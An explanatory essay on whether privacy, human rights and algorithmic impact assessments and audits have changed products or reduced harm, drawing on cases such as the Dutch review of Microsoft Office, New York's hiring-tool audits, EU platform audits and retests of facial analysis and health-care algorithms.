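The best example of a privacy assessment that changed a product is the Dutch justice ministry's 2018 assessment of Microsoft Office. The ministry negotiates software contracts for about 300,000 public employees, and it had a consultancy, Privacy Company, assess the version of Office on their computers.

Besides reading Microsoft's documents, the consultants used the programs, recorded the data sent back to Microsoft and compared it with what the company told its customers. Office was sending diagnostic data about up to 25,000 types of events, and 20 to 30 teams of engineers worked with the data. It could include the subject line of an e-mail or a sentence run through the spelling checker. Microsoft had not published a full description of the data, and users could not switch off the collection. The assessment, which the ministry published in November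 2018, listed eight high risks.

The ministry then negotiated new contract terms, agreed in May 2019, that limited what Microsoft could do with the data and let the government check its compliance. Microsoft also gave administrators settings to reduce the flow of data and released a tool that displays it. Privacy Company repeated its measurements that summer and found that the new terms and updated software had dealt with the high risks in the desktop programs, but that some high risks remained in the online and mobile versions. In November 2019 Microsoft announced similar terms for its business customers worldwide and credited the Dutch ministry.

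This is unusually good evidence of change, because the same testers checked again after the repair. It also comes close to evidence of outcomes, because if the harm is that a company collects people's data without their knowledge, collecting less reduces that harm. Nobody showed, however, that an employee had suffered anything worse.

The ministry had leverage that few buyers have, because Microsoft wanted to keep 300,000 users and a good reputation with other governments. But smaller buyers can act together, as Dutch universities and schools do through SURF, which buys technology for them. SURF had Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot assessed and in December 2024 advised its members not to use it because of four high risks. By September 2025 Microsoft had made changes, and SURF lowered its rating of the remaining risks to medium. Twenty cities that use the same hiring program could try commissioning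 an assessment together.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Human rights assessments mostly rest on weaker duties than environmental or privacy assessments. Under the United Nations' 2011 guiding principles, companies should look for harm to human rights before they start a new activity. They should judge its severity by its scale, its scope and how far it can be remedied, the same criteria UNESCO's form uses. The principles aren't binding law, so the company usually decides when to assess, whom to hire and what to publish.

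Facebook did not commission a human rights impact assessment of its role in Myanmar until 2018, the year after the army began its campaign of killing and expulsion against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, in August 2017. Activists and researchers had been warning the company since 2013 that people in Myanmar were using Facebook to stir up hatred against the Rohingya. Stecklow (2018) of Reuters, in *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, found that in early 2015 only two people who reviewed posts for the company could speak Burmese. The assessment, *Human Rights Impact Assessment* by the consultancy BSR, came out in November 2018.

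Critics have faulted the consultants for what they chose to measure, but the report came more than a year too late to help the Rohingya who fled or died, whatever it measured. Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. By then it already had 99 Burmese speakers reviewing posts, whom it had begun hiring under pressure from journalists, activists and the UN. The report's advice on later dangers, such as the 2020 election, may have been more useful.

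Assessors in 2013 could have asked how Facebook would find incitement in a language that almost none of its reviewers could read, without needing to predict a massacre. Hiring 97 more reviewers in 2015 would have cost a company of that size very little. Nobody can know how much violence this would have prevented, since the army had other ways to spread hatred and did the killing itself.

### When does an assessment change a decision?

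Several conditions recur in cases where an assessment made a difference, but none is enough alone. Researchers have mostly studied projects that were already famous or controversial, and nobody has assigned assessments at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did with auditors.

The right **timing** for an assessment depends on whether somebody still has a decision to make. Dutch officials had used Microsoft Office for years before the ministry assessed it, but the assessment still worked because a contract was open for negotiation. Starting early isn't enough. The Norwegian company Telenor examined human rights risks before it opened its phone network in Myanmar in 2014. After the military coup of 2021, the new rulers wanted it to help with surveillance. Telenor sold the business in 2022, and rights groups protested that its customers' records would go to a buyer with links to the military.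 The city's best opportunities for an assessment are before it signs a contract and at each renewal.

Publication allowed the fisheries agencies to attack the Westway assessment and other governments to learn what Office was sending to Microsoft. The State Department also published its passport assessment, but it contained too little for anyone to use. Carers would likewise learn nothing from a city that published "fairness risk: medium". The city would have to publish how many people with career gaps applied and how many of them advanced.

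Somebody also needs the power to refuse and a reason to use it. The Dutch ministry could switch suppliers, at least in principle, and its own employees' data were at stake. The board reviewing the Utah railway could also have refused. It predicted more oil wells and more pollution, weighed them against the other factors in its governing statute, and approved the railway. That may have been the right decision, but the power to refuse doesn't guarantee that anyone will give much weight to people who have no part in the decision. The city's personnel department could reject the program but saves time by keeping it, so the council would be a better judge.

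According to Taylor, outside challenges made agencies listen to their own biologists. A challenge also exposed the shortcomings of the facial recognition assessment in Wales. But challenges can fail, as when the ski resort's opponents lost in the Supreme Court. They can also backfire, because agencies that expect a lawsuit have an incentive to write down everything, which helps explain why the assessment of an 88-mile railway ran to 3,600 pages. Some challenges have worked without a lawsuit. Letters from the public changed the passport, and Microsoft gave way in a negotiation. The carers' charity might achieve more with a right to comment and get a written answer before the city signs than with a right to sue three years later.

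Of the conditions, assessors most often neglect measurement after the decision, as Buckley's 3% figure suggests. Privacy Company's second round of tests is the exception, and it caught the risks that remained in the online and mobile versions. Someone also has to check that the measurements are honest. Factories in Gujarat had their pollution measured every year, but many of the readings were false.

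The city could start with one sentence in the assessment: "Six months after launch, applications with a two-year gap will advance at least 95% as often as matched applications without one." The charity could send its pairs of applications on that date, and the contract could specify what happens if the forecast is wrong.

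## What have legally required AI assessments produced so far?

Laws that mandate AI assessments have produced several years of paperwork in Canada, New York City, the European Union and the Netherlands, but they rarely require a forecast that someone could check six months later.

### Canada's points system

Canadian federal departments have to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they let software make or support decisions about people, such as who gets a visa or a benefit. It is an online questionnaire in which answers earn points. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the version of May 2026 has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. Suppose a department wanted to use a hiring program like the city's and scored as follows on risk:

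| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | The hiring program (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 | 27 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 24 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The program scored 53% of the maximum, so it is at level III (high impact). Scores up to 25% are level I (little or no impact), those above 25% and up to 50% are level II (moderate), those above 50% and up to 75% are level III, and those above 75% are level IV (very high).

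The department deducts 15% from its risk score only if it earns at least 80% of the 77 points available for safeguards, which takes 62 points. The hiring program's score would stay at 90 with 61 points, but with 62 it would drop to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, which would move the program down to level II.

That single point matters because a department's duties depend on the level. At levels III and IV a person has to make the final decision, while at level II the software can decide alone. The department might earn its last point by planning how to document feedback from consultations, and could then let the program reject applicants whose forms nobody has read. Rewarding safeguards makes some sense, since a system with well-checked data and a working appeal is less dangerous than one without, but the program could still penalize career gaps with all of these safeguards in place.

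The instructions also tell departments to pick the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department that never asked how the program treats carers can therefore get a lower risk score than one that asked and found a problem.

The weights are debatable too. Questions about data can add as many as 55 points, more than the 52 for effects on things like rights, health and income. A system with the worst possible answers about its decision and its impact would get 60 points, or 36% of the maximum. Those points alone would put it at level II, although no real system would score zero on everything else.

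The department needs a peer review before launching a system at level II or above. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) calls for at least one expert at levels II and III and at least two at level IV. The reviewers check the answers, the evidence of bias testing and the plans for appeals, but they don't have to repeat the tests. The department publishes the review or a summary, and may reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. The guide allows reviewers to be paid but lists payment as a possible conflict of interest, which is stricter than most commercial auditing practice.

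Two published assessments, both made with older versions of the form, show how the levels work. A system that helps sort employment insurance work scored 30 points for risk and was rated level I, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, so it needed no peer review or public notice. IRCC (2023), Canada's immigration department, gave one of its tools 52 points for risk. The tool's 35 points for safeguards earned no deduction, and it was rated level II. That assessment is public, but in it the department warns that it may keep the tool's rules secret to protect the immigration system, so applicants may be able to learn that the tool has a moderate impact but not what it looks for.

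### Who reads the Canadian assessments?

The published assessments give a patchy picture of what the government uses. In 2024 the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of them came from the immigration department, and that their quality depended on who had filled them in. When the government later compiled a register of its AI systems, it drew on access-to-information requests and replies to parliamentary questions as well as the assessments, according to the OECD. The duty to complete an assessment covers only software involved in decisions about people, so many systems in the register may not need one. Comparing the two lists therefore would not give a compliance rate.

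The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the same review does, however, mention an immigration and refugee lawyer who reads the documents to understand how the department's software affects clients. This benefit depends on publication, so a confidential audit report could not provide it. The carers' charity could use a Canadian-style assessment in the same way, provided the department had recorded that the program considers employment gaps.

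All of this is output evidence. Canada could easily collect some change evidence too, because departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again shortly before launch. If the first version of the hiring program's assessment recorded that the program counted gaps and the second recorded that it did not, readers would have reason to ask whether the assessment led to the fix. But departments are only expected to publish the second version.

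### New York's audits without a pass mark

The best-studied law is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. It bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The employer must post a summary of the audit online and tell applicants about the tool.

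The law doesn't require any particular result. If our city were New York, it could publish its ratio of 0.70 and keep using the program. Other laws against discrimination would still apply, and a published ratio below 0.80 might help someone sue, which gives employers a reason not to publish.

The definition of a covered tool makes this easy. Broadly, the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight can therefore argue that it needs no audit, even though an employer that gives more weight to the same software's score does need one.

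Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs wasn't covered, and others may have hidden the report deep in their websites. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no report can't tell a violation from a lawful omission.

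The penalties don't make up for this. At $1,500 a day, the maximum for one continuing violation would be $547,500 a year. Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost an employer much more. Enforcement relies on complaints, and they knew of none. An applicant would have to suspect that the employer used a tool and that the law covered it before complaining about the missing audit.

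In one collection of published audits, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. The published audits would look the same whether hiring software in New York is mostly fair by this measure, or employers with worse results kept those results private or stopped using the tool.

### What the published audits measured

A later and larger collection looks less favourable. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. This is more compatible with the earlier figure than it seems, because Wright and colleagues' 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each. Even if only 4% of those were below 0.8, that would average more than one per report.

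A bigger problem is that a ratio in these audits may not describe what happened to applicants. Many tools only produce a score, and the employer chooses the cut-off. For these tools, the auditor reports how many people in each group scored above the sample median.

The city's program shows how misleading this measure can be. Suppose half of the 208 applicants with career gaps score just above the median, but none reaches the higher cut-off needed to advance. If half of the other applicants also score above the median, the audit will count 300 of the 600 people in group A and 200 of the 400 in group B. It will report a ratio of 1.00, although the city's real ratio is still 0.70.

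Missing information adds to the uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and in several audits these applicants outnumbered those who had. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. In their example, 27 of 100 known applicants from one group advance, while the most successful group has a rate of 30%, so the reported ratio is 0.90. If another 50 applicants gave no details and all belonged to the first group, its real rate could be anywhere from 27 in 150 to 77 in 150, and its ratio from 0.60 to 1.71.

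By this method, 70% of the ratios could actually have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that those applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the share fell to 28%. That still leaves a lot of uncertainty about a number that readers are likely to take as the result.

Auditors may use invented test data when there are too few real applications, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor gave fictitious applicants scores from a random number generator instead of the tool. Random scores will show roughly equal results for every group, whether or not the tool is biased.

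An auditor may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can legally post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from HireVue seemed to contain results from the same analyses. Pooling makes sense for an employer with few applicants, but each employer may set its own cut-off.

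Pooling can even hide discrimination within one employer. If a company rejects most of the women who apply as engineers and most of the men who apply as receptionists, the merged figures may look balanced. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) notes that the city's guidance does not distinguish between impact ratios for single positions and ratios for pooled data, and that its sample calculation appears to merge all the data.

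Some auditors and vendors present the results in a way that gives readers a different impression. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including in audits where most applicants' details were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect. The law covers only race and sex, so auditors do not have to examine disability, age or time spent caring for a relative.

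### Who checks New York's employers?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one possible violation among 32 companies it reviewed, while the auditors found 17 among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers.

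The Comptroller's announcement, reposted on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. These employers most need checking. The result also helps interpret null compliance, because it suggests that at least some of the missing audits are violations.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the Comptroller made 13 recommendations and that the department promised to adopt most of them. DCI carries out bias audits for employers, so it benefits if they expect stricter enforcement. The promise is the main change to come from the law so far, but it concerns how the department will work and doesn't show that any employer repaired a hiring tool.

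It's also hard to tell from the audits whether the tools have changed. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023, and only 13 of them had a successor in 2024. Some of these successors used data from the same period as the earlier report, and some employers had replaced the old report at the same web address. Many audits didn't identify the version of the tool, so a better ratio could come from a repaired tool, different applicants or a new way of choosing the data.

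Local Law 144 has produced some evidence of outputs, though less than its supporters probably hoped. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. New York could have learned more by sending matched applications to a sample of employers before July 2023 and again a year later.

### Europe's platform audits

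The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search, to assess their risks and undergo an audit. Every year, each must examine how its service could contribute to broad harms, including harm to fundamental rights, public debate and public health, and act on the risks it finds. The platform then hires an auditor to check whether it has met this and its other duties under the Act. According to *Doing Audits Right? (2025)*, the platform should then correct any deficiencies, report on what it did and undergo another evaluation.

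Two rounds of audits have appeared, at the end of 2024 and of 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the auditors' opinions on individual duties:

| Auditors' opinion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG also counted 19 negative overall opinions out of 23 in the second round. Failing one duty is generally enough for a negative overall opinion, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds.

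Platforms could have repaired their faults, but the improvement in the table has other possible explanations. Four platforms had their first audit in the second round. The percentages also exclude duties on which an auditor reached no conclusion, so the average can improve when a negative opinion in one round is replaced by no opinion in the next. The counts can also depend on how opinions are recorded. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the largest share of any platform, perhaps partly because its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the Act and KPMG applied it to every duty in that article. KPMG also carries out some of these audits itself.

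### How auditors handled vague duties

The Act requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks but has no settled measure of how well they must do it. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 reports from the first round and found that auditors mostly checked procedure in response. They looked at whether the platform had a documented process, had matched each risk with a countermeasure, and had its paperwork in order.

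A platform must carry out an extra assessment before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks it must assess. At least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do so. None named a feature that should have had such an assessment. Naming one would have required the auditor to decide what "critical" means.

Platforms often supplied the missing criteria themselves. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found platform-defined benchmarks in the audit reports. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on a narrower duty, about how influencers disclose advertising. It found that even there, auditors understood the duty differently and tested it with different degrees of care, yet judged all eight platforms compliant. The Knight-Georgetown Institute concludes that the value of an audit depends on which firm conducts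 it and how that firm defines the terms.

The auditors were in a difficult position because a bold interpretation of a new law could turn out to be wrong. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advised its members that they should often withhold their opinion on duties the European Commission was already investigating, since the Commission might have evidence the auditor hadn't seen. In the first round, auditors followed this advice on the risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Albert points out that an outside opinion was most needed in those cases.

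FTI Consulting, which audited X, did not follow the advice and was the only auditor to give negative opinions on the risk duties. Among other things, X had told FTI that it had assessed the risks from its use of data, but could not produce the assessment. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts online while showing them to fewer people. FTI objected that X had considered only how this policy reduced risk, and not how it might also add to risk.

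X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. It hired BDO for the next round, and BDO withheld its opinion on the duties under investigation. The case suggests that a large technology company can shop for an auditor as easily as a factory in Gujarat can, though X may have had other reasons for the switch, and some audit laws require companies to change auditors periodically.

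Auditors gave firmer opinions where the duty was precise. For example, a platform must promptly tell anyone who reports illegal content what it decided and how to challenge the decision. In the second round, 43% of audit reports gave a negative opinion on this duty. An auditor can settle whether a platform complied by checking a sample of dated replies, as in a SOC 2 audit.

### What did enforcement add?

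According to KPMG, by about the end of 2025 the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations. Three had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a €120 million fine, which X received on 5 December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. The investigation of how X handles systemic risks was still open.

The clearest change in a product came from the duty to assess risks before launch. TikTok launched its Lite Rewards program, which gave people points for activities such as watching videos, without the assessment that the Act requires. The Commission opened an investigation, and in 2024 TikTok withdrew the program from the EU. The withdrawal came before the first audits were published, so the audits did not cause it. It is evidence that a legal duty to assess can change a product when the regulator is willing to act within weeks.

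The most telling evidence about harm is discouraging and concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that millions of such advertisements had been displayed billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-generated images of public figures appearing to recommend an investment. Meta had identified the risk in its yearly assessments, but the Commission found that it "remained largely unchanged" over the first four.

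If the Commission is right, Meta wrote four assessments and users remained about as exposed as before. The finding is preliminary, and Meta can still respond. Scammers also adapt, so Meta may have made a real effort just to keep the risk from growing. But the Commission considers some basic measures missing or inadequate, such as ways to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk. After the Commission opened its investigation of Meta in April 2024, the auditor withheld its opinion on Facebook's and Instagram's risk duties, so the audits do not show whether Meta met them.

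Regulators have also pursued other matters. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* concerns how TikTok's recommendations can draw users into "rabbit holes" of harmful videos. Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) reports on a kind of weakness that auditors had often criticised at other platforms. Regulators may have used the audits to decide what to investigate, but they also gather their own evidence, and no audit report has yet demonstrably led to a repair.

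### A public auditor in the Netherlands

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the Dutch government's spending and performance, published an audit of nine algorithms that government bodies used for tasks such as checking passport photographs, assessing benefit claims and predicting where crime would occur. The court's staff do not work for the agencies they audit or compete for their business.

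The Court had written its own criteria beforehand, which combine security with ethics. Its auditors examined who was responsible for the algorithm, how good the model and data were, whether the agency protected privacy, and whether it had ordinary computer controls such as access restrictions. They considered ethical questions, such as bias, in all of these areas.

Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. Failures among the other six included weak protection against unauthorised access and a lack of checks on the results. The police, for example, did not check their crime prediction system for bias. Some agencies had outsourced the development and running of an algorithm without settling who was responsible for what, a mistake our city could easily make.

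This result is much harsher than most that company-paid auditors published in New York. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Court checked more things and chose its nine algorithms partly for their effect on citizens. But the result at least shows that an auditor with public authority and its own criteria can fail most of what it examines and publish the names.

The 2022 audit covered only nine algorithms and doesn't show how many people the failures had harmed. In 2024 the Court surveyed 70 government organisations and counted 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only about 5% were in the public register of algorithms. The 2022 audit had evidently not made assessment routine across the government.

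From autumn 2023 to spring 2024, other Dutch officials used a questionnaire on fundamental rights to assess 15 government algorithms, in a pilot that the Centre for Digital Humanities at Utrecht University helped run. The pilot's report, published by the Government of the Netherlands (2024), recommended that municipalities using the same algorithm share their assessments. This would help our city, since a neighbouring town may already have found out how the hiring program affects carers. The pilot is evidence of output because it produced assessments and practical advice.

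### Duties that have barely begun

The EU's AI Act will require public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some banks and insurers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk AI systems. These include hiring software, so a European city would have to do an assessment before using it. The city would describe how it intends to use the program, who could be affected and how, what it will do about the risks, and how people can complain. Ragnedda and Ruiu note that the Act encourages the city to involve affected people only "where appropriate", so the city might never speak to a carer.

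There are no compulsory assessments to study yet. The duty to carry them out was supposed to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay until December 2027 at the latest. Ragnedda and Ruiu wrote in August 2026 that a political agreement had postponed the high-risk requirements while officials complete the standards and guidance. They see this as a chance to improve the assessment, for instance by requiring consultation with affected groups.

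Colorado passed a law imposing a similar duty on private companies in 2024. As passed, it would require an employer to assess a high-risk hiring system every year and after any substantial change. The state's attorney general could ask to see the assessment, but the employer would not have to publish it. Lawmakers moved the starting date from February to 30 June 2026 after companies objected to the cost, so no company has yet had to complete a yearly cycle.

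Since April 2025, American federal agencies have followed White House budget office rules on "high-impact" AI, which roughly means systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency has to test such a system before use, write an impact assessment, monitor the results and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and must stop using any system that doesn't meet the rules unless a senior official grants a waiver. Eight months is too short to judge the effect on people, but the rules should soon yield simple evidence of change, namely how many systems agencies have switched off and how many they have kept running under a waiver.

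## Have checklists or audits measurably reduced harm from AI systems?

Researchers have seldom measured the harm from AI systems before and after a checklist or audit. They have run small experiments on what engineers notice and decide, and have retested a few products after an audit. Even if American agencies published a full list of the AI systems they have switched off, it wouldn't show whether anyone was better off as a result. Medical researchers have studied checklists on a much larger scale, and their results give reason not to trust an early success.

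A checklist can reduce harm only if people act on it. An engineer has to notice the problem, want to fix it, and persuade whoever controls the product. The fix then has to help people outside the company.

### What engineers notice and decide

The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, intends its code of ethics as a basis for decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, only that the company had strong ethical standards. The others saw a short version of the code, with a link to the full text.

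Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations. In one, a developer could either copy the company's data onto a personal drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 84% chose to stay late, with or without the code. The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals.

With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 27 percentage points or more on a single question, so it could have missed a modest effect. On a question about the duty to report a problem, 71% of the professionals with the code and 59% of those without it gave the same answer, a difference that could be chance or a small real effect. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment tested the text of the code more than the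 effect of mentioning ethics at all.

A news story may have influenced some students more than the code of ethics did. One situation in the study resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. None of the 19 students who recalled the scandal were willing to write such software, while some of the others were. But students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so McNamara and colleagues only suggest that real cases could influence decisions. The city's checklist could include the story of a rejected carer beside its question about employment gaps.

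Documents about a specific product may work better than a general code. A datasheet describes a dataset, including who collected it, what it contains and what it is suitable for. In the dissertation *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems.

Boyd gave 23 engineers a fictional assignment from a jewellery chain that wanted to use facial recognition to identify thieves. The engineers received 171 photographs, of which about 89% showed people who appeared to be white and 71% showed men. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. Boyd asked all 23 to think aloud while they worked out a plan.

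Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem before anyone asked, compared with four of the 12 without a datasheet. One engineer without a datasheet looked at the photographs and thought they were "almost uniformly distributed". An engineer with a datasheet had been skipping much of it as irrelevant, but said "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable" after reading that nobody had analysed the effect on the people in the photographs.

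Even if datasheets made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 22% of the time. The datasheet itself also mentioned two of the problems. Boyd asked directly about ethical or legal issues during the interview, and by the end 22 of the 23 engineers had mentioned at least one. A colleague who asks that question at the right moment might therefore help as much as the datasheet. Boyd mainly measured what the engineers noticed, and few of them decided what to do about it.

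The datasheet in the experiment was also more complete than many real ones are likely to be. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* describes a study in which 14 practitioners at a large technology company answered questions from a datasheet. It concluded that current approaches to documenting data were mostly improvised and short-sighted. A datasheet on the city's past hiring decisions would help carers only if its writer knew and recorded that managers had turned away people with gaps in their work history.

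An engineer who notices the problem still has to get the product changed. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. They had often established release procedures, documentation and reusable tools, but this work frequently did not change the product. Ethics staff had no authority over products, found it hard to convince colleagues of harm that had not happened yet, and had different deadlines and goals from the product teams.

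Ethics specialists were more successful when they could present a problem as a legal risk or a product defect. A specialist at the city's supplier could probably get a crash fixed, and perhaps a violation of employment law, but would find it harder to get the penalty for career gaps removed if it was legal and customers liked it. The interviews can't show how often this happens, and product managers might describe it differently. Still, the interviews suggest that a company's count of completed ethics reviews is a poor guide to what its products do.

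### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and allergies before an operation and counting the instruments afterwards. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced at eight hospitals in eight countries with 3,955 treated after. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The share of patients for whom teams carried out all six of the safety measures that the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%.

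Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, and Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly whether they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after they introduced it, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. After adjusting for differences between patients, deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The results were compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the checklist may have helped a little, but it didn't come close to halving deaths.

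The difference has several plausible explanations. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so some of their improvement may have had other causes. Their eight hospitals also had local teams committed to the project, and some had much more room for improvement. In Ontario, three months may have been too short for surgeons to change their habits. Hospitals there reported almost perfect use of the checklist, but the researchers did not watch the operations, and a nurse can tick every box after the patient has left the room. Lucian Leape, a specialist in patient safety, argued in an editorial published with the study that the most likely explanation was that surgical teams weren't really using the checklist.

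An AI company can complete its checklists the same way. Its engineers may also have no agreed next step after ticking "risk of unfair treatment", whereas a surgical team knows what to do if the patient has an allergy. Hospitals record every death, but nobody counts the good applicants whom a hiring program rejected.

### Testing the product again

In 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs made the most mistakes on women with darker skin. Like security researchers, they sent the companies the results before naming the companies publicly in February 2018.

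Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the original audit had left out:

| Company | Named in the original audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error for everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
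| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit, and all three products improved most for the group with the highest error rate. This is strong evidence of change because outsiders, rather than the companies, measured the products both times.

Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might also have improved from an even worse start, which weakens the comparison with them. The named companies may already have been working on new versions. The researchers also reused the same photographs, so a company could have tuned its program to that kind of picture, and the program might do worse on blurred images from a security camera. Still, it is very unlikely that all three companies independently decided to concentrate on darker-skinned women in the same few months.

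A lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean less harm, because harm depends on what people do with the program's answer. Getting someone's sex wrong may only irritate them in a photo album, but could get them locked out of a changing room. A more accurate program may also attract more customers and so make more mistakes in total. If a program misclassifies 20% of the 1,000 women it examines, 200 women are affected. If the company cuts the rate to 2% and the program then examines 50,000 women, 1,000 are affected. Some uses, such as surveillance of protesters, may become more harmful as accuracy improves.

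Harm from hiring software would be easier to trace. If the supplier removed the penalty for career gaps and the city's staff interviewed the applicants who then passed the screening, researchers could count how many got jobs. But the staff might reject the carers at the interview, leaving them unemployed even though the program had become fairer.

### A repair measured in patient records

The health-care program that predicted costs instead of medical need was re-tested in a similar way, with a similar gap at the end. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared black and white patients whom the program had scored the same. At the score that automatically put patients forward for extra help, black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

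Ragnedda and Ruiu cite a projection in which the black share of the selected patients rises from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation in which researchers replaced healthier white patients with sicker black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the same score. The researchers also trained new programs on different goals, which is closer to what a company could do. Black patients made up 14.1% of those with the highest scores when a program predicted total costs, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. Changing the goal helped a great deal, but much less than the simulation might suggest.

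The researchers then contacted the program's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer tried a score that combined predicted health with predicted costs, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

This shows that a repair was possible and that the company took part in testing it. The 84% reduction was in biased scoring, measured in existing records. Showing that harm fell would require evidence that hospitals used the new score, that more black patients got extra help, and that the help made them healthier.

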